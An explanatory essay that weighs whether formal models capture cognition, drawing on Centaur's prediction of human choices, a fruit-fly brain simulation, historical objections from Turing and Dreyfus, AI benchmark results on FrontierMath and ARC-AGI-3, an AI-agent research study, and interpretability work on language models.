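*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a single program intended to predict people's choices in many kinds of psychology experiment. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, and added a small set of new numbers to train. The training data, Psych-101, consist of 160 experiments rewritten as text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. In many of the experiments, a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines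 with unknown payouts. Centaur receives the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by averaging −ln *p* over the choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A lower score is better, and giving each of two options a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' existing models, each designed for a particular kind of task, 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the person's choice, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

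Binz and colleagues also used experiments that were not in the training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task, with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

These are impressive results for a single program, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, but here each model had to use the same settings for everybody. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also recommends examining such a system's training data carefully before interpreting its performance. This matters for Centaur because Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which may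 have included descriptions of similar experiments.

### Missing and misleading instructions

Some critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in people's choices and makes little use of information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still did better in two. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, though they acknowledge that it did best with the original text.

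The order to output J is a doubtful test of understanding, because the rest of the text still showed what the participant had done, which often included pressing other keys. If a story says that a woman was told to press J and ignored the order 30 times, a sensible reader will expect her to keep ignoring it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) likewise describes Centaur as continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, never taking part in one itself. On this view, Centaur always performs the same task, however many experiments the stories describe, so it isn't a general model of the mind.

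Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on their own models, which they trained on Psych-101 in much the same way. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained after they removed information, and averaged the results over 27 experiments. Without instructions, 84 per cent of the advantage remained. When they also replaced what participants had seen and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did slightly worse than chance. So past choices alone were not enough to predict the next one in most experiments. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered texts were unlike the training data, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that such models ignore the task.

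### Prediction without reproduction

A model can predict a person's choices well and still behave quite unlike a person when it runs on its own. Suppose someone plays slot machine A 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then plays machine B 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It will miss only the switch to B, which is the choice that shows learning. If the same model plays by itself and starts with A, it will play A forever.

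Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on its own in a similar task. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the rates swapped. People usually change machines within several rounds of such a swap. Centaur adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more like a person. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must work out a hidden rule that sometimes changes, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

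Binz and colleagues had also run such simulations, with better results. In a slot-machine task that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points per choice, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how the share of good choices changed from round to round, and found that Centaur did not resemble people in this respect. A program can therefore match people's overall earnings without reproducing how their choices change over the course of the task.

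Centaur also lacks some ordinary human limits. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes similar tests by the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues. These findings count against Centaur as a model of people, but they don't suggest that human memory is beyond formal description, since it is easy to write a program that forgets most of a long list of digits.

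Binz and colleagues report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour. They used Psych-201, which covers about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Newer generations of models predict people better before this training, but the training also worsens their predictions more than it did in older generations.

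### Prediction without explanation

Even a perfect version of Centaur might explain very little. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur has none of the basic constraints on human thought, and that even if it behaved exactly like a person, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned. Oh and Gobet, who build such models, agree that they are not theories of cognition because they propose no mechanism.

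The critics are right about Centaur on its own, but people can use its predictions to find explanations. Binz and colleagues examined an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. An AI system suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the choices less well than Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the new model had not, where people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the model fitted the data as well as Centaur, and a reader could understand it.

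*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes this approach further. AI agents designed experiments, Centaur simulated 25 participants for each, and the agents developed theories from the results. The study then compared these theories with data from ten human experiments that had not been used to develop them, and reports that theories from simulated data can generalise to people. Because the explanation in such cases comes from the theory, the theory has to hold for people, even if Centaur does not think as they do.

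### What larger models and more data add

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. With suitable training, a model with 600 million parameters did as well as their copy of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many. Eight of the models, trained in the same way, scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and each doubling of the training data brought a smaller improvement than the last. This looks like a noise ceiling, but Oh and Gobet acknowledge that their training method may not extract everything in the data. As with any ceiling estimated by a program, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the limit comes from noise or from something that all these programs miss.

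The results were very different on 18 unfamiliar experiments from outside Psych-101, where the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033 and the larger ones were clearly better. Only three of the 14 models beat the best language model that had received no training on human choices. Oh and Gobet found no sign of a ceiling on these experiments and suspect that training on a wider range of experiments would help more than adding participants. For now, the shortfall on new tasks seems to come from a lack of suitable training.

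### Simulating a worm and a fly

Some researchers start from the nervous system instead of behaviour. The most common form of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recent recordings of how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system, which the wiring alone does not predict well. One reason is that the map omits the chemical signals neurons send outside their direct connections.

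Shiu and colleagues simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly, using a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. When a connected neuron fires, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of connections between the two. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The researchers took nearly all the model's settings from earlier studies and left only one free, the strength per connection.

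Researchers imitated the taste of sugar by activating a fly's sugar-sensing neurons in a simulation. A motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, then fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the actual wiring.

The researchers next activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the simulation and, with light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95 and was wrong about four. Overall, it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent, so the ten correct predictions out of 11 are better evidence for the model than its overall score. Across all 164 predictions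 that Shiu and colleagues could check, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

In one of its surprising successes, the model predicted that a group of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae would hardly activate a neuron involved in grooming, despite having 78 connections to it. Recordings from living flies confirmed this. Sapkal and colleagues have also used the model to identify neurons that regulate walking.

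Some of the model's failures may come from features of living neurons that it leaves out. Simulated neurons stay silent until something activates them, but some living neurons are always active and have an effect when another neuron inhibits them. This may be why the model missed the role in feeding of Phantom neurons, which probably inhibit other neurons. The model also missed the role of Usnea neurons. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these neurons use neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include. When they suppressed, only in Usnea neurons, a gene needed to make neuropeptides, feeding changed in the same way as when they silenced the neurons.

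The model also leaves out direct electrical links between neurons, differences in neuron shape, and internal states such as hunger. It has no body and does not learn. So far it has predicted parts of a few short reactions, which is far from reproducing everything a fly can do.

### Missing data and a gap in principle

The experiment on Usnea pointed to a signal missing from the model, one that scientists could measure and add. Before then, the model's failure could have been explained equally well by the neuron doing something that no formal model could capture. Nobody has done a comparable experiment for most of the errors in models of worms, flies and people, so it is still unclear whether those errors come from missing data or from a limit on what formal models can describe.

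Both sides can also explain away unwelcome results. A defender of formal description can blame every failure on something that nobody has measured yet. Critics such as Landgrebe and Smith, who think no mathematical model can represent a brain well enough, can dismiss every success as partial. Further research could separate the two explanations, because they lead us to expect different results:

| What researchers could examine | If data are missing or the models are poor | If there is a gap in principle |
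|---|---|---|
| The shortfall as models gain data, detail and size | It keeps shrinking | It levels off above zero |
| Models built on different assumptions | They fail in different places | They fail in the same places |
| Behaviour that people or animals repeat reliably | Better models come to predict it | Part of it remains unpredictable |
| A small nervous system after scientists have measured every known influence | The simulation matches it | Particular neurons still behave differently from the simulation |
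| The same methods applied to a computer program | They leave a similar shortfall | They leave little or none |

Suppose three successive improvements reduce a model's shortfall from 0.20 to 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.02. It would be reasonable to expect further work to remove most of the rest. If the shortfall instead fell from 0.20 to 0.16, then 0.15, and stayed there while researchers tried very different kinds of model, it would become more plausible that no model could close the gap, even in principle.

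A model of a brain process may stop improving before its predictions are fully accurate, even if the process is computable. Some computable processes, such as cryptographic hash functions, are extremely hard to learn from examples. Before treating the shortfall as evidence that the process is not computable, researchers would have to show that their methods succeed on computer programs about as complicated as the brain process, and nobody yet knows how to compare their complexity.

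None of the studies described here has found this pattern. Models of human choices are still improving on unfamiliar experiments, and some of the fly model's errors have plausible ordinary causes. The worm may be the best animal in which to look for the pattern, because it has so few neurons. If scientists could record every electrical and chemical signal that reaches one of its neurons, and the neuron still responded consistently in a way that no simulation predicted, they would know where to look for new physics. A critic who had used a theory to identify that neuron in advance would have much better evidence than any general shortfall in the models' predictions could provide.

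## What the performance of AI systems shows

A model like Centaur has to match human behavior, including mistakes, while most AI systems only have to do a task well. The performance of most systems is therefore evidence about whether a program can reproduce an ability, which is one sense of capturing intelligence. Since the first computers, critics have claimed that machines could not have certain abilities, and a few of these claims were specific enough to test.

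### Turing's list of objections

In 1950 Turing listed things that people thought no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new". He thought people believed this because they had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useful for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

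Machines have since done some of the things on Turing's 1950 list of what people said machines could never do. AlphaZero learned chess from experience, and language models use words properly by most ordinary standards. Enjoying strawberries and cream, also on the list, involves conscious experience, and no performance could settle whether a machine has that. Turing remarked that many of these objections were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

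The objection about novelty goes back to Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because knowing a set of rules does not mean seeing all their consequences at once. He also doubted that people could be sure their own original work had not simply grown from what they had been taught.

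According to an online summary, *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, an OpenAI model solved an open problem about hypergraphs, which are networks in which one link can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution, and other models later solved it too. If "really new" means a correct result that nobody had found before, a program has produced something really new. The result would still meet this definition if the model only combined known methods, as much published mathematics does.

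### Dreyfus on chess

Dreyfus argued in 1965 that chess programs have to ignore some moves to save time, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He added that this was only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle work through every possible game.

He also argued for a limit in principle. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. If a program kept refining its definition of danger, the definition would eventually become circular, whereas a human player makes the idea only as precise as the position requires.

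Dreyfus also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile but detailed memo by the AI researcher Papert (1968), describes a game Papert arranged between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which the program won easily. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs and had made no prediction. In an interview quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt later remembered Dreyfus making a much stronger claim than the printed one, in statements of the form "computers will never be any good for chess".

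Greenblatt's program also beat a player rated 1500 in 1967, according to the chess software company ChessBase. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, the subject of Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007). The match refuted any suggestion that the problem of defining danger prevents strong play. A program can use a rough definition and then look several moves ahead to see whether it loses the piece. The match did not strictly refute the claim that people would always win some games, since Kasparov won one of the six.

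Dreyfus was more pessimistic about everyday activities such as translation, which he considered completely beyond digital computers. Neural networks running on digital computers now translate ordinary language well. He was more accurate about the method. He quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a machine whose individual components have no simple, easily described functions, which fairly describes a neural network. But he did not foresee that an ordinary computer could run one. Papert thought that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail, and judged all possible computers by the tiny machines of the first decade.

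### Mathematical problems

Penrose's argument from Gödel concerns only procedures that people could know to be sound, so no list of problems solved by AI systems can refute it. But Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man* also summarizes his broader view that people see certain mathematical truths through understanding, which depends on consciousness and which no computer can imitate. If difficult mathematics requires such understanding, programs should do badly at it.

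FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a test. Tier 4 is its hardest part.

| Date | Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | About 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

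The second and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI, which makes GPT-6 Astra, rounds the last score to 98 per cent.

The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI changed the problems in between. Digital Applied (2026), a trade website, reports that the revision corrected 135 problems across FrontierMath and removed 12. Models generally scored higher afterwards, which suggests that some correct answers had been marked wrong because of the old errors. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from the corrections. However, the rise from 13 to 38 per cent came before the revision, on the original problems.

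OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of this, since it solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

These results refute the claim that no program could solve problems of this kind. Penrose could reply that the programs succeed without understanding. This reply is consistent, but then solving very hard problems is no longer a sign of the understanding he has in mind, and he would have to name some other mathematical achievement that requires it.

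### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, consists of games that come with no instructions, whereas a FrontierMath problem states what the solver has to find. The player has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent.

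By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, obtained this score with its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes, so this is the fairest figure for comparing models.

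ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Its best score was then 99.9 per cent, and it scored 98.6 per cent at the effort setting that had previously produced 62.7 per cent. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37 points missing from the earlier score came from how it kept track of its work, not from a limit on what it could learn.

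On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the second harness used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had thought that even a successful program might need many more actions than a person.

This counts against a sweeping version of the argument about relevance, because nobody told Astra which features of a game mattered. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that each game is still a small world. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

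### Open-ended research

Research is closer to a large world, since part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out long series of actions, the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the character of the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

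The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, so even specialists had underestimated them.

The papers themselves were poor. One scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

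The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They had other AI programs review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed serious faults, such as hand-picked examples, among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats where they should have started again. This looks like the relevance problem in practice, since the agents had the important information but did not pick it out.

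Still, the study covers only two questions, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one system, but a later model might perform differently.

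### What successes and failures can establish

One success is enough to refute the claim that no program could do a task, unless the program already had the answers. A failure is much weaker evidence for that claim, because it may come from a poor method, too little training or an awkward harness, and a program written a year later may find the same task easy. Kirgis and colleagues' results are good evidence about what people could delegate to those agents in mid-2026, but weak evidence about what any program could ever do.

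Many earlier claims about what machines cannot do have failed, but that doesn't show that every remaining one will. Turing's warning about the English children applies here too. Chess, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 all have results that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train programs for such tasks. The research questions had no such check. If programs continue to do much worse where success is hard to score, critics will have a pattern to explain, though the first explanation to consider would be the lack of a training signal.

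When an AI system succeeds at a task, people often decide that the task never needed real intelligence. Turing compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. Each time we explain an ability mechanically, we can call it a skin and look for the real mind underneath. Either we reach the real mind, or we come to a last skin with nothing inside. We can't determine which from AI systems' performance, because Searle and Harnad never denied that a machine might produce the right behaviour, and Astra's scores are equally compatible with its understanding the games and with its understanding nothing.

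### Systems that work and that nobody can fully explain

Deep Blue's programmers could explain how it evaluated a chess position because they had written the procedure. A language model's procedure for answering questions was not written by anyone but lies in billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The weights and the short program that uses them are a complete formal description of the model. Anyone who has both can calculate the model's response to any input, apart from deliberately random choices, but nobody can fully explain why these weights produce good answers.

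Turing proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, and he predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anybody to predict new answers by studying old ones. Anyone who had the program's text could have predicted them easily. With a language model, we can have the whole text, predict every answer by running it, and still be unable to explain how it produces them.

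Researchers have explained some parts of how AI systems produce their answers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy whose components respond to recognisable topics, then traced how these components affected one another. Components for Texas became active first and helped to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with components for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital.

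The same team found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So a model's account of its own method can be wrong. The team's technique gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then it revealed only part of the computation.

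In ARC-AGI-3, Astra recorded the rules and positions in a compact shorthand that people can decipher, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It did best when it could also carry forward reasoning that the testers could not see, so its notes may not fully explain its performance.

Engineers have therefore been able to reproduce abilities without a theory of them. This supports van Rooij and colleagues' view that building a system is not enough to explain cognition, and it weakens Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers would first need a mathematical model of the brain. A language model is a formal system, and researchers can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again, but they still cannot fully explain it. Our inability so far to explain how a person thinks is therefore no evidence that a formal system could not carry out that thinking.
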